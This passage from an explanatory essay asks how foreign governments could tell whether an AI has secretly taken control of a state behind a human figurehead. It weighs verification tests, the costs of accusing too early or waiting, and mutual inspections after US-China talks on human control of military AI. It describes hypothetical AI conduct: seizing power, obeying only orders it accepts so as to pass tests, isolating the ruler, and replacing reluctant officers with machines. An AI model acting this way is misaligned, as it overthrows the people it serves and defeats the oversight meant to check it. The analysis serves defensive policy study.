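An AI could defeat this comparison by carrying out every order it didn't object to, and the ruler might never give any other kind. The visitor would then need him to order something the AI would resist, such as permanently giving up its command of the army. He would give the order aloud to an officer in front of him, and the visitor would watch what the troops did. But a ruler who was fully in control might also refuse, because he wanted the AI to run his army, and a more decisive test would require him to give up more.

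A visitor who found a discrepancy would have to decide whether to tell the ruler. If the ruler believed the visitor, he might try to take back control, and an AI that was listening could isolate him before he spoke to anyone. But he would be more likely to suspect a trick, because an enemy who wanted the country to switch off its defences would have good reason to claim that its computers had deposed him.

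### Accusing too early or waiting too long

A false accusation of AI rule would do harm even if it didn't lead to fighting. The ruler would probably see it as a pretext for overthrowing him, expel the few foreigners who could observe him, and hide more carefully. Officers who believed the accusation might mutiny against a living leader. Making a true accusation in public would warn the AI and might show it which of its imitations had failed.

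Delay also carries risks. An AI that was still consolidating its power could replace reluctant officers with machines, leaving fewer people who might reverse its orders. The risk to foreigners depends partly on what the state does, and one that followed a dead ruler's orders and left its neighbours alone might be no more dangerous a year later.

A simple calculation compares the two costs. As before, p is the probability of AI control. F is now the cost of a false accusation, and d is the cost of each month's delay if an AI really is in control. Waiting t months for a test that would settle the question is better than accusing now if:

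t < (1 − p) × F / (p × d)

If p is the 16.5% from the earlier worked example and a false accusation would do as much harm as two months' delay, the government can justify waiting about ten months. If p is 50%, it can justify waiting two months. The calculation assumes that the test will give a clear answer, which is doubtful for a sincere figurehead, and that each month of delay does the same harm, which is false if the AI is about to take over the army.

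Waiting to accuse anyone is less risky if the government protects itself in the meantime. RAND's players identified some measures they would take whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Secure communications would also help. Players in one run pointed out that the rogue AI had probably compromised ordinary telephone and data networks.

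A government could also ask for tests without saying what it suspects, if every state had to take them. Such a requirement could build on the US-China talks of November 2026. Trump and Xi agreed there that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, although no written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. But neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

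Mutual tests would make a request look less like an accusation, and a refusal would be slightly more suspicious if most other states had accepted. But Washington would have to let Chinese inspectors watch an American president countermand his own military systems. It would probably refuse, for the same reasons that a dictator who was still in control would.
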